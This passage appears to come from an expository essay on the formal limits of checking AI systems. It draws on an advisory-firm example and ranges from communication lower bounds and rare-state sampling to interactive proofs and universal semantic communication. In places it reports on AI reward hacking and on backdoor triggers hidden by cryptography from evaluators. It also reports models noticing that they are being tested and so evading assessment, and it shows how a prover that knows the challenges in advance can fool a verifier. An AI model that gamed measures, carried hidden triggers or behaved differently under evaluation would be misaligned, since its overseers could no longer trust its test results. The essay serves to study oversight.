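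For one employee, one AI agent and five objectives, the minimum is therefore 28 bits. For a million objectives it is 5.6 million bits, or 0.7 megabytes, which is smaller than many photo files. The bound becomes prohibitive only when the number of objectives grows exponentially. If a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts needs a separate objective for each of its 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, the minimum is about 7 × 10³⁰ bits.

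Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but this follows only if human values are an exponentially long list with little overlap. In the proof, each objective has its own inputs, so the agents learn nothing about one objective from another. Human values may overlap more, since someone who knows what a client considers a betrayal of trust can guess a good deal about what the client considers a lie.

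The N² factor looks less secure than the factor M. The 2025 proof adds up the bits for every pair of agents, but a single message can serve many pairs. In the proof's own example, the agents could pass a rounded running total down a line and send the result back, which takes about 2N messages instead of a number that grows with N². This makes little difference to a firm with one agent to check. Nayebi calls the number of values the more fundamental bottleneck in *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary of his work for a wider audience, because people mostly need AI systems to agree with them rather than with each other.

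The size of the state space can matter even when there is only one objective. Nayebi considers protocols in which each bit changes the likelihood of any state by at most a fixed factor and the agents first construct shared starting beliefs in a particular way. For these protocols, the lower bound rises to Ω(M N² [Dν + log(1/ε)]), where D is the smallest number of states for any objective and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs start. Forty yes-or-no facts give about a trillion states. Agreement is still possible in principle, since Nayebi also gives an algorithm that reaches it after a number of messages that grows in proportion to D.

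All this assumes that the agents cooperate honestly, which is why Nayebi calls it a best case. A dishonest agent could mislead the firm by reporting whatever score would end the conversation, and even two honest agents can agree on a wrong score.

### Rare states that sampling leaves uncovered

Real agents cannot average over a trillion states, so they estimate their expectations from samples. Nayebi uses a "needle in a haystack" example to show how many samples this can take. Two agents have nearly the same beliefs and differ only about a rare state, by an amount ν. Under the type of sampling protocol he analyses, they need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can send the first message, because with fewer they will probably never come across that state. The firm's 3,000 requests have the same problem. If the agent would empty every client's account in one state with a probability of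 one in a million, its average score over 3,000 samples would most likely be perfect.

Nayebi then makes the needle exponentially rare, with ν proportional to e⁻ᴰ. With only 50 states, the agents would need around 5 × 10²¹ samples. But a state that is equally rare in use would hardly ever do damage, since at a billion uses a second it would occur about once in 160,000 years. The result is more worrying for moderately rare states with very large losses, and for states that are rare in the samples but common in use, like snow in Srivastava's example.

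Nayebi infers from this and the bound involving D that reward hacking, which means scoring well on the designers' chosen measure while failing to do what they wanted, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The theorems support the weaker claim that overseers with limited samples will leave some states unchecked. Whether a trained system does anything harmful in those states depends on how it generalises from the states covered in training, which the theorems don't address.

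### Testing the cases that matter most

Nayebi recommends concentrating on "safety-critical slices", the situations in which a failure would do the most harm, rather than trying to cover all states evenly. This can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. For example, if one request in 10,000 comes with a forged authorisation and the agent accepts 1% of the forgeries, its overall failure rate is one in a million. The firm would then need to test about 3 million random requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it tests only requests with forged authorisations, 300 are enough for the same chance.

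To test the system on forgeries, the firm must know in advance that they are a likely weak point and be able to produce convincing ones. To estimate an overall failure rate, it must also know how often forgeries occur in practice. The firm learns nothing from these tests about kinds of failure nobody thought of.

Choosing test cases also helps only if failures follow a pattern that the evaluator can guess. Srivastava considers a system whose triggers are scattered as if at random over all possible inputs. Until the evaluator finds one, every new question has the same small chance of being a trigger, whatever strategy the evaluator uses. Such triggers are equally rare in use, which limits the harm, but a developer can remove that limit with cryptography. Srivastava proves, under standard assumptions about functions that are hard to invert without a secret key, that whoever holds the key can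 set off the unsafe behaviour at will, while an evaluator without it has almost no chance of detecting the danger in feasible time. If a developer did this, the firm would have to rely on blocking bad transfers as they happen.

Another approach gets more information from each test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query will draw out an unwanted response, and uses the highest of these probabilities to predict how risk will grow when the model receives many more queries. This could warn the firm before any failure occurs. The method requires test queries representative of future ones, and the study did not examine what happens when they aren't. An agent whose behaviour switches sharply, like Santos-Grueiro's grid agent, could show almost no risk on every test query and still be dangerous.

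Targeted tests may be especially easy to recognise. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details. The advisory firm has less of this problem because its agent would handle transfers every day, so a test transfer would not stand out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

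Nayebi also suggests repeatedly checking behaviour over a short, fixed period, and proves that this is feasible. The overseer then has to know that harm will show up within that period. For example, an assistant that steers clients toward a bad product over several weeks might pass every one-hour check.

### Using fewer objectives

Nayebi also recommends keeping M small. In his summary, he is optimistic that a short list will be enough for many deployments. A coding agent, for instance, has to write complete, working and well-documented code, but it does not need to settle moral questions. The advisory firm might list three objectives: the agent makes only authorised transfers, keeps portfolios within their risk limits and protects clients' data.

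Whoever writes such a list must already know what can go wrong. An agent could meet all three of the firm's objectives while persuading a client to authorise an investment in a fraudulent product that appears to fall within the risk limit. No test based on the list would count this as a failure.

Nayebi proposes corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction and shutdown by people, as a list of objectives that would suit almost any deployment. He gives five, in strict order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large side effects and do the task. One reader objected that an agent maximising expected scores in strict order would in practice attend only to the first objective, because it could never be certain that it had fully satisfied that one. Nayebi replied that the first four are tests of the agent's next step, not long-term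 goals, so the agent can satisfy the first by waiting. The reader accepted this as a formal answer but thought it would be hard to build an AI system that is short-sighted in this way.

A short list of objectives makes agreement easier but doesn't make rare states easier to find, since Nayebi's needle construction needs only two agents and one objective.

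## Checking answers from an untrusted prover

The advisory firm may only need to know whether one particular answer is right, such as a figure in a client's risk report, rather than how the agent behaves in general. For some kinds of answer, a checker can establish this with near certainty whatever system produced it, even one built to deceive. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the check concerns a single output rather than a program's behaviour on every input. The firm also doesn't need test cases that resemble real use, because it is checking the real answer.

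### A test for matrix products

Estimating the risk of a portfolio often involves multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose the agent is given two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and returns a matrix C that it claims is their product, AB. Each of the million entries of AB is a sum of 1,000 products, so recomputing AB by the usual method takes a billion multiplications.

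The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster test in the 1970s. The firm fills a column r with 1,000 entries, choosing 0 or 1 for each by tossing a coin. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. If C is the right product, the two columns always match. The test multiplies a matrix by a column three times, and each takes a million multiplications, for a total of three million.

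A wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C, so that C passes exactly when every entry of Dr is zero. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is a sum that includes d times entry j of r. With all the other coin tosses fixed, changing entry j of r from 0 to 1 changes the sum by d, so at most one of the two values can make the sum zero. Twenty trials with fresh coin tosses therefore miss a wrong product with probability at most 1/2²⁰, just under one in a million. They take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

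For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the agent returns 51 instead of 50. The test detects the error with the column (0, 1) or (1, 1), but not with (0, 0) or (1, 0).

The error bound is the same whether a wrong C comes from a broken program or from an adversary with unlimited computing power. It holds for every A and B because it comes from the firm's own coin tosses, whereas the bound in the previous section's sampling calculations depended on how often a failure turned up in tests. The firm has to receive C before it tosses the coins, because an agent that knew r in advance could change C without changing C times r.

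Freivalds's test therefore works no matter which system produced the answer, but it only checks matrix multiplication. It doesn't show that A and B contain the right data, or that their product is a sensible measure of risk.

### Program checkers and the problem of memory

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, gave a general definition of such tests. A *program checker* for a function f receives an input x and a program P that somebody claims computes f. It can run P on x and on other inputs of its choice. It must then do the following with high probability:

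- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts P's answer on x.
- If P is wrong on x, the checker reports a fault.

If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject P's answer. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker's own work to take less time than computing f, so that it wouldn't simply repeat the calculation.

One checker works on every program for f, including those not yet written. The summary of an early US research grant on the subject, available on Grantome, describes checking as a compromise between verifying a program, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

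The definition assumes that P is a fixed function, so its answer to a question doesn't depend on what the checker asked before. This makes false claims much easier to catch. Suppose P claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, when no such colouring exists. The checker picks a random border and asks, one at a time, for the colours of the countries on either side. Because P is fixed, its answers amount to a single colouring, which must fail on at least one border, so checking enough random borders will expose it. A prover that remembers the first question can pass every time by answering the second with a different colour.

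The same difficulty arises when the verifier reads only a few symbols of a long written proof. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) explains that the verifier must either hold the entire proof or have a guarantee that the prover can't change it once the verifier starts reading.

An AI system is harder to check in a conversation because each reply can depend on everything said before. An overseer with a copy of the weights can remove this dependence by restarting the model before each question and fixing its random choices. The advisory firm could ask each question in a new session, but if the developer runs the model, the firm can't be sure that nothing carries over.

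### Interactive proofs and the sum-check protocol

Interactive proofs work even when the prover remembers every question and adapts its answers. The usual definition allows an error of up to 1/3 in both completeness and soundness, because the verifier can make the error arbitrarily small by repeating the protocol.

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary proof, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier checks it, to a proof in a book. Letting the verifier ask questions, which a reader can't do with a book, helps because the prover must commit to each answer before it learns the next question. The sum-check protocol, which underlies most of the results below, uses this repeatedly.

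Take the polynomial g(x, y) = x + 2xy and do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The prover claims to know the sum of g over the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 0, g(1,0) = 1 and g(1,1) = 3, so the true sum is 4. An honest exchange goes as follows:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 4. It also sends the polynomial in X obtained by adding up g over y alone, g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 4X.
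2. The verifier checks that the values of 4X at 0 and 1 add up to the claim: 0 + 4 = 4. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and works out that 4X is 28 there. The prover now has to show that g(7,0) + g(7,1) = 28.
3. The prover sends g(7,Y) = 7 + 14Y.
4. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 28: 7 + 21 = 28. It picks another random number, say 5, and works out that 7 + 14Y is 77 there.
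5. The verifier computes g(7,5) = 7 + 70 = 77 directly from the formula for g. The numbers match, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims the sum is 5. It can't send 4X, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 4 and the verifier would reject. It might send 5X, which passes the first check. At the challenge 7, 5X is 35, so the prover must now defend the false claim that g(7,0) + g(7,1) = 35. It can send 7 + 21Y, whose values at 0 and 1 are 7 and 28, which add up to 35. But at the challenge 5, this polynomial gives 112, or 11 modulo 101, whereas g(7,5) is 77, so the verifier rejects.

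The prover could have gone undetected by luck. The verifier accepts only messages of the form a + bX, and two different polynomials of this form agree on at most one of the 101 possible challenges. A false first message therefore has at most a 1/101 chance of matching the true polynomial at the challenge. If it does match, the remaining claim is true and the prover can finish honestly. The second message gives the prover another 1/101 chance. The total probability of accepting a false sum is at most 2/101, or about 2%, and four independent repetitions reduce it to below one in six million.

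The challenges must be unpredictable. A prover that knew the first challenge would be 7 could send 86 + 35X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 86 and 121, which add up to 207, or 5 modulo 101. Its value at 7 is 331, or 28 modulo 101. The verifier would then confirm the true statement that g(7,0) + g(7,1) = 28 and accept the false sum.

The protocol saves the verifier work when the sum is large, though not when it has only four terms. With 60 variables, the sum has 2⁶⁰ terms, but the verifier reads only 60 short messages and evaluates g once. If g has degree at most d in each of n variables and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, the probability that the verifier accepts a false sum is at most nd/p, which is negligible when p is large. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) develops the theory in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so trust in the protocol doesn't have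 to depend on human readers alone.

### Everything that polynomial memory can decide

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan used this protocol around 1990 to prove statements of logic. They replaced true and false by 1 and 0, "not x" by 1 − x, and "x and y" by the product xy. The formula "x and not y" becomes x(1 − y), which is 1 if x is true and y is false, and 0 otherwise. Summing such a polynomial over every combination of zeros and ones counts the assignments that make the formula true. A prover can therefore convince a weak verifier that a formula has *no* such assignment by proving that the sum is zero, using a prime large enough that a nonzero count cannot leave a remainder of zero. The same method can prove that a network has no tour visiting every point once, a claim for which nobody knows a short written proof.

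Shamir soon extended the method to statements that alternate between "there is" and "for every", such as "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move...". This covers every problem in PSPACE, including who can force a win from a given position in Hex. Interactive proofs can't go beyond PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can calculate the best that any prover could do against a given verifier by going through all possible exchanges one after another. The class of problems that interactive proofs cover, IP, therefore equals PSPACE.

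This changes what some of the hardness results about reading code imply. Yao's result that it is coNP-complete to verify that no input leads to catastrophe applies to an overseer working alone. Every coNP problem is in PSPACE, so a powerful enough prover could convince the firm that a system has no harmful input without the firm trying the inputs itself. The prover could even be the suspect system. This method still cannot settle undecidable questions, because every problem in PSPACE is decidable.

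One practical example comes from model checking, which tests whether a system with finitely many states obeys a rule about its behaviour over time. *iSMC* (2026) describes a model checker with interactive certification, so a user can check its verdict without trusting the whole program.

The theorem requires a fully formal statement of the claim and an honest prover powerful enough to carry out its part. In the general protocols, the prover may have to add up exponentially many terms. A system that reads 1,000-bit messages has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, and no physical machine could sum over that many unless the problem's structure provides a shortcut. Without a shortcut, completeness means little in practice, but soundness still holds, so a prover too weak to prove a true claim can't prove a false one either.

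A formal statement also matters because the verifier in the example had to evaluate g at (7,5), even though the original sum used only zeros and ones. This is possible when g is a formula. If g stood for a person's judgement of whether a reply misleads a client, zeros and ones could encode the possible replies, but nobody could say what the judgement would be at 7. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes this limit in terms of an oracle, a black box that a computation may consult, and notes the lack of interactive proofs for computations with an arbitrary oracle. This lack is one reason for the interest in debate, which uses two competing provers. *How to Avoid Debate* instead studies a single prover that runs in polynomial time and an even faster verifier, both of which can consult the oracle.

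### Provers of ordinary power

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the prover in Shamir's protocol takes more than polynomial time even when the problem is easy. Their own protocol, first published in 2008, is for a client that sends a feasible computation to an untrusted server and wants to check the result in much less time than the computation takes. One of their examples is SETI@home, in which volunteers' computers searched radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. A volunteer could save effort by skipping the search and reporting that a recording contained nothing.

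They describe a computation as a circuit, a network of elementary operations. Its size S is the number of operations, and its depth d is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. For an input of n bits, the costs are:

- The honest prover's time is polynomial in S.
- The verifier's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S.
- The length of the messages is d multiplied by a power of log S.

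The protocol starts from the claimed output and works back through the circuit one layer at a time. At each layer, a sum-check reduces a claim about that layer's values to a claim about the layer below. The last claim is about the input, and the verifier can check it directly. A true claim always passes, while a false one has at most a 1/2 chance of passing each run, so 20 independent runs are again enough for an error below one in a million.

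The verifier saves a lot of work when many operations can run in parallel, as in a matrix product. It may save nothing when nearly every step depends on the previous one, because the circuit's depth d is then close to its size S. The circuit must also be regular enough for a short program to describe it, because the verifier doesn't have time to read the whole circuit.

Goldwasser and colleagues require only the honest prover to be efficient. They assume nothing about how powerful a dishonest prover is or how it adapts. If an AI system were the prover, the guarantee would be just as strong for a far more capable system, which is true of few other oversight methods.

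However, the client learns only that a specified computation produced a specified output. A developer could use such a proof to show the advisory firm that a reply came from the model the firm had examined and not from a later update. The proof would not show whether the reply was good advice.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) surveys proofs of this kind together with cryptographic methods that keep the model secret. It also covers proofs that a developer followed a stated training procedure, or that a decision tree was trained under a fairness constraint. Proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving a single use of it, because training runs for a long time, often involves random choices and takes orders of magnitude more computation.

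Rounding is another obstacle. Sum-check relies on exact arithmetic, but neural networks normally compute with rounded numbers, and different hardware may round differently. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) addresses this problem and cites a version of sum-check for approximate computations that Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues presented the same year.

### Training a model to prove its answers

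None of this shows whether a trained network can act as the prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train one. A user can't tell from a model's average score whether to trust a particular answer, so their "self-proving" model gives an answer and then proves it to a verifier that people have written by hand and shown to be sound.

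A model's *verifiability* is the probability that it convinces the verifier on an input drawn from a given distribution. If verifiability is β and the verifier's soundness error is s, the model's answers are correct with probability at least β − s. Verifiability is an average over inputs, so it can fall when the input distribution changes. Soundness covers every input and every prover, so the same change doesn't make the verifier easier to fool.

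The test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. The model proves this by sending the numbers 1 and −1, and the verifier checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159 and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide this difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. A false answer of 51 fails the first check because 51 doesn't divide 212. A false answer of 1 passes the first check but fails the second, because adding whole-number multiples of 212 and 159 always gives a multiple of 53. The verifier therefore never accepts a false answer, which means the soundness error is zero.

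Amit and colleagues trained small networks with 6.3 million parameters in several ways. An ordinary network learned only the answers. Others learned from transcripts, which contained the answer and an accepted proof. One of these was then trained further with reinforcement learning, which made the outputs the verifier had accepted more likely. The last kind learned from annotated transcripts, which also showed intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate the proof.

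| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The network trained on plain transcripts was nearly always right but could prove only about three fifths of its answers. A user who accepted only proven answers would never accept a wrong one, but would reject the 38.5% of answers that were correct but unproven. Training on annotated transcripts nearly eliminated this problem, with only a small loss of accuracy. It took 100,000 training steps and was far quicker than reinforcement learning, which took four million steps and more than a month on one graphics processor. The networks also proved answers for pairs of numbers that needed more steps than the annotations showed, so they were not just copying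 the steps they had seen.

The experiment demonstrates the approach only on a toy problem, since Euclid's algorithm finds both the divisor and the proof almost instantly. Each new task also needs its own verifier and, with these methods, its own trained model. The model sends just one message, so the experiment didn't test whether a network can sustain a proof over several rounds of questions.

Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which later became common in training language models, as an adoption of their method. The two are similar in how they train a model, but a reward that compares the model's answers with stored solutions can improve the model without giving users a way to check a new answer that has no stored solution.

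### Language models as provers, and weaker verifiers

General-purpose language models have since taken on longer proofs. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on a benchmark called Merlin-Bench. Each model had to convince a program of a true claim by following a set protocol, and could write and run code. Of the benchmark's 100 cases, 36 need only a single written certificate, 40 require several rounds of interaction, and 24 use existing tools for checking mathematical proofs and software. The protocols' soundness error, which is the chance that the program accepts a false claim, is at most 1/2²³, or about one in eight million.

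OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 cases on average over three runs, including 21 of the 40 with several rounds. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra passed about 41, including 9 with several rounds. These results partly reflect how Shu and colleagues chose the cases, since they kept only those that at least one weaker model had failed. They also confirmed that a capable model could complete each case within ten minutes when given the problem's hidden structure and a reference solution. Many failures therefore occurred because the models did not find the solution unaided.

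Other failures came from carrying out the protocol badly. Errors in handling the protocol or the tools occurred in 44% of the multi-round cases that Sol failed and 58% of those that Terra failed. Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised Terra's passes from 9 to 14 of the 40 cases. Access to tools made a bigger difference. On 18 of the single-certificate cases, Sol passed 12 with tools and 2 without.

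These failures mean an overseer misses some useful answers, but they don't lead it to accept false ones. Since all the claims were true, the benchmark measures how often a model can prove something it is trying to prove. It doesn't measure deception, which is unnecessary for claims of this kind because the mathematics already limits what a deceptive prover can achieve.

That protection weakens when the verifier has no proof of soundness. Hammond and Adam-Day, in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), train the verifier as well as the prover, which could extend the approach to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier by hand. But people have to estimate a trained verifier's error rate from examples, so the firm would again be judging a system by samples of its behaviour, this time the verifier. The estimate may not hold for a prover that searches for errors the verifier misses.

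*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person as the verifier, who questions a model about an answer it has already given. An earlier paper by Zhang and Sedoc assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds, while the new paper allows for human mistakes. Twenty coin tosses can reduce the error to one in a million only because they are independent. An employee who overlooks a flaw in an argument once will probably overlook it again, so asking them 20 times may hardly reduce the error.

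## Getting answers from a helper with no shared language

In an interactive proof, the verifier distrusts the prover, but both know what the messages mean. In the sum-check protocol, for example, the prover knows when to send a polynomial and the verifier knows how to read it. Juba and Sudan studied the reverse situation, in which the helper is willing but the party who needs help doesn't know the helper's language.

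Juba and Sudan present the problem as a story about Alice, an extraterrestrial, who contacts Bob, on Earth, by radio. An everyday version is connecting a computer to an unfamiliar printer. Normally, a third party who knows both machines writes a driver. Juba and Sudan asked what Bob could do without such a third party.

Juba and Sudan's first draft, dated 12 February 2007, contains the core of the theory in Definitions 2.1 to 2.4 and Theorems 2.3, 2.5 and 3.4. In September 2007 they issued a new version, retitled *Universal Semantic Communication I*, and in 2008 they published the work at STOC, a major conference on the theory of computing.

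In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed Lincos, a language for radio messages to distant civilisations that share no language with the sender. To teach a sign for "equals", the sender transmits one pulse, the sign and one pulse, then five pulses, the sign and five pulses, and so on until the recipient understands. Juba and Sudan object that this assumes a "humanlike" recipient, and that Freudenthal gives no way to tell how many examples are enough. They avoid the problem by giving Bob a goal and asking only whether he achieves it.

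Bob is a program that runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. His goal is to answer a hard yes-or-no question, such as whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Hex. Alice has unlimited computing power. If Bob understood and trusted her, he could ask her for the answer, even to an undecidable question.

### Which helpers count as helpful

Bob can't get help from an Alice who stays silent or sends random noise, so the theory has to exclude such an Alice. But it can't require Alice to help Bob in particular, because that would assume the language problem is already solved. Juba and Sudan therefore require only that she could help somebody.

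Let L be the set of inputs for which the right answer is yes, such as all winning Hex positions. Definition 2.1 calls Alice *L-helpful* if there is some polynomial-time user, Carl, who can talk to her about any input and then give the right answer with probability at least 2/3, whatever messages she exchanged before he arrived. Carl speaks Alice's language, and Bob doesn't know who Carl is.

The condition about earlier messages excludes an Alice who masks her answers. Suppose she has chosen a secret random bit for each round of the conversation. She answers truthfully when the bit is 0 and swaps yes and no when it is 1. Her answers contain all the information needed, but to Bob they look like coin tosses.

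Without the condition, this Alice would count as helpful, because a program that happened to have her first bit built in could ask one question in the first round and read the answer correctly. But if Alice has already exchanged messages with someone else, a later bit applies, and the built-in bit is right only half the time. No finite program can hold the right bits for every possible starting point.

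If Alice used the *same* secret bit in every round, she would be helpful, because either a simple program that takes her answers as they are or one that reverses them would read her correctly.

Bob also needs the condition because he works by trial and error, and his failed attempts become part of the conversation. If Alice stopped replying after the first meaningless message, she could help Carl but not Bob.

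Many real systems, such as an online account that locks after three wrong passwords, fail this test. By extension, if an overseer took Bob's place, the AI system would have to pass the same test. A confused start to a conversation might make a language model useless for the rest of it, unless the overseer can restart it.

### Trying every interpreter

Definition 2.2 sets two requirements for a *universal* Bob. First, he must answer correctly with probability at least 2/3 when working with any L-helpful Alice, in expected time polynomial in the input length. The polynomial may depend on Alice, since some Alices take longer to use than others. Second, his probability of giving a wrong answer must be at most 1/3 with every Alice, including unhelpful and malicious ones. Juba and Sudan include the second requirement as a sensible precaution ("Trust, but check") even for someone who trusts the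 helper.

Theorem 2.3 states that a universal Bob exists for every PSPACE-complete problem. One such problem is deciding which player can force a win from a given Hex position on a board of any size.

Bob doesn't know Carl's program, but he can list all possible programs in a fixed order, and Carl's must be somewhere on the list. Sudan (2009), in *Universal Semantic Communication*, a set of lecture slides, calls each candidate an *interpreter*. In the Hex example, an interpreter takes a position, exchanges signals with Alice and returns yes or no. Bob uses the interpreters as follows:

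1. He picks an interpreter, a time limit and a guess at the answer, for example "yes, the first player can win".
2. He starts an interactive proof of the claim that his guess is right and plays the verifier himself.
3. Whenever it is the prover's turn to send a bit, he works out a Hex position that is winning exactly when the best possible prover would send a 1. He gives this position to the interpreter and uses its answer as the prover's bit.
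4. He repeats the whole proof many times. If the verifier accepts in most of the repetitions, he announces his guess and stops. Otherwise he moves on.

Step 3 depends on the problem being PSPACE-complete. Computing the best prover's next bit takes only polynomial memory, so the task can be efficiently converted into a question about a Hex position. An Alice who can only judge Hex positions can therefore supply a complete proof without knowing she is doing so.

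A wrong interpreter is unlikely to mislead Bob, because the soundness of an interactive proof holds whatever the prover does, and Alice and the interpreter together count as a prover. If Bob's guess is false, they can convince him only with small probability, whether the interpreter garbles Alice's words, reverses them or makes up answers without consulting her. If his guess is true and a wrong interpreter happens to produce a proof he accepts, he still gets the right answer. Most wrong interpreters fail to produce a proof, and Bob loses only the time he spent on them.

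He also has to avoid getting stuck, since some interpreters run forever and he can't tell in general which ones. So he works in phases. In phase i he runs the first i interpreters, giving the j-th one up to 2^(i−j) steps. In phase 4, for example, the first four interpreters get 8, 4, 2 and 1 steps. In phase 5 those four get twice as many, and a fifth interpreter gets one step.

Suppose Carl's program is tenth on the list and needs 1,000 steps. It first gets enough time in phase 20, when its limit is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps. The limits for all the interpreters over the 20 phases add up to about 2.1 million steps, not counting the repetitions of the proof. If the program were eleventh, the total would roughly double. Its position on the list doesn't depend on the size of the Hex board, so Bob's running time still counts as polynomial. But the constant factor grows exponentially with the length of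 Carl's program. Juba and Sudan prove that, under a standard assumption, no universal Bob can avoid this exponential growth.

Bob may try a huge number of interpreters, so even a small chance of error on each could add up. To limit the number of trials, he runs a brute-force search for the answer alongside them and stops when either method finishes. The search takes 2^p(n) steps, where n is the length of the input and p is some polynomial, so Bob can make at most about 2^p(n) attempts.

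On each attempt he repeats the proof n + 18p(n) times. If a single proof accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, the probability that a majority of k independent repetitions accept it is at most e^(−k/18), by a standard bound. For n + 18p(n) repetitions, this is e^(−p(n)) · e^(−n/18), which is small enough that the total error over 2^p(n) attempts stays below e^(−n/18). For an input of 250 bits, that is less than one in a million.

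The brute-force search also guarantees that Bob eventually stops if Alice is no help, but only after exponential time. Until then, he can't tell an unhelpful Alice from a helpful one whose interpreter he hasn't reached. Similarly, an overseer using this method that had no confirmed answer by its deadline wouldn't know whether the system was useless or merely hard to understand.

### Problems that are easier than the hardest in PSPACE

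*Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) slightly oversimplifies the earlier result by saying that Alice can help Bob if and only if his problem is in PSPACE, because it also matters which problems Alice can solve. If she can judge Hex positions, Bob can use her to solve any PSPACE problem by converting it into Hex. But if she can solve only one problem, which is in PSPACE but isn't among the hardest there, the questions a prover has to answer may be too hard for her, in which case step 3 fails.

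Universal users exist for a problem exactly when its yes answers and no answers both have *competitive* interactive proofs. In such a proof, an efficient program can play the prover's part if it can look up answers to the problem itself. This result is Theorem 9 in the appendix of *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2011). Juba and Sudan credit it to Juba's thesis and his joint work with Goldreich and Sudan, and compare it with Blum and Kannan's characterisation of the problems that have program checkers, which also uses interactive proofs.

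Some qualifying problems are far easier than PSPACE-complete ones. Sudan mentions breaking cryptosystems, many of which rely on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. If Alice can find the factors, she doesn't need to take part in a long proof, because Bob can multiply them together and check that each is prime. This partly answers one of the main criticisms of the work that Sudan lists: "Who wants to talk to a PSPACE-complete server?" Nobody has such a helper, but it is much easier to imagine one that can solve some checkable problem that Bob can't.

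### Why the method stops at PSPACE

Theorem 2.5 shows that universal communication can't go beyond PSPACE. It applies when Bob knows so little about Alice's language that he can't rule out any translated version of an Alice he might be talking to. A translation here is a function that converts messages in polynomial time and can be reversed in polynomial time. Definition 2.4 calls a class of Alices *semantically closed* if it contains every translation of each of its members. A translated Alice may behave in any way when she receives a message that isn't in her language.

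Under this assumption, if a problem is outside PSPACE, every Bob fails to solve it with at least one helpful Alice in the class.

The first step shows that some Alice, not necessarily a helpful one, can mislead Bob. Suppose no Alice could, so his chance of a wrong answer is at most 1/3 with every Alice. With a helpful Alice, he finishes in an expected p steps, so he takes more than 6p steps with probability less than 1/6. Now replace her with an Alice who always sends the message most likely to make Bob finish within 6p steps. He then finishes in time with probability above 5/6 and is wrong with probability at most 1/3, so he gives the right answer in time with probability above 1/2.

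As with interactive proofs, a machine with polynomial memory can work out this Alice's messages, and so which answer Bob is more likely to give. The problem would then be in PSPACE, contrary to assumption. So for any problem outside PSPACE, someone must be able to mislead Bob. Sudan points out that the Alice in this argument needn't be malicious, since a misunderstanding could reasonably lead her to cut conversations short.

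The second step turns a misleading Alice into a helpful one. Suppose she misleads Bob about some input x, and his longest message to her has 40 symbols. We can construct a new Alice who replies to messages of up to 40 symbols exactly as the misleading Alice does. If a message starts with 41 zeros, she ignores the zeros and replies as a helpful Alice would. The new Alice is helpful, because a user who starts every question with 41 zeros gets the right answers. She also belongs to the class, because adding the zeros is an efficient translation. But Bob never sends a message that long on input x, so he gets the misleading replies and gives the wrong answer.

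Misunderstanding leads to the same boundary as distrust because, for every liar, there is a helpful Alice who looks just like that liar to anyone who doesn't know how to address her. To succeed with every helpful Alice, Bob needs protection against every liar, just as the verifier in an interactive proof does. Believing that Alice means well doesn't let him solve any problem that a suspicious verifier couldn't.

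A helpful Alice may be able to tell whether any given program stops, which is an undecidable problem. The theorem implies that no Bob can reliably get these answers from all such Alices without knowing something about their languages. Juba and Sudan apply this to virus detection and spam filtering, which they think may require Alice to solve undecidable problems. An overseer who knew nothing about a superhuman AI system's language would face the same limit in trying to learn from it whether arbitrary programs are harmless.

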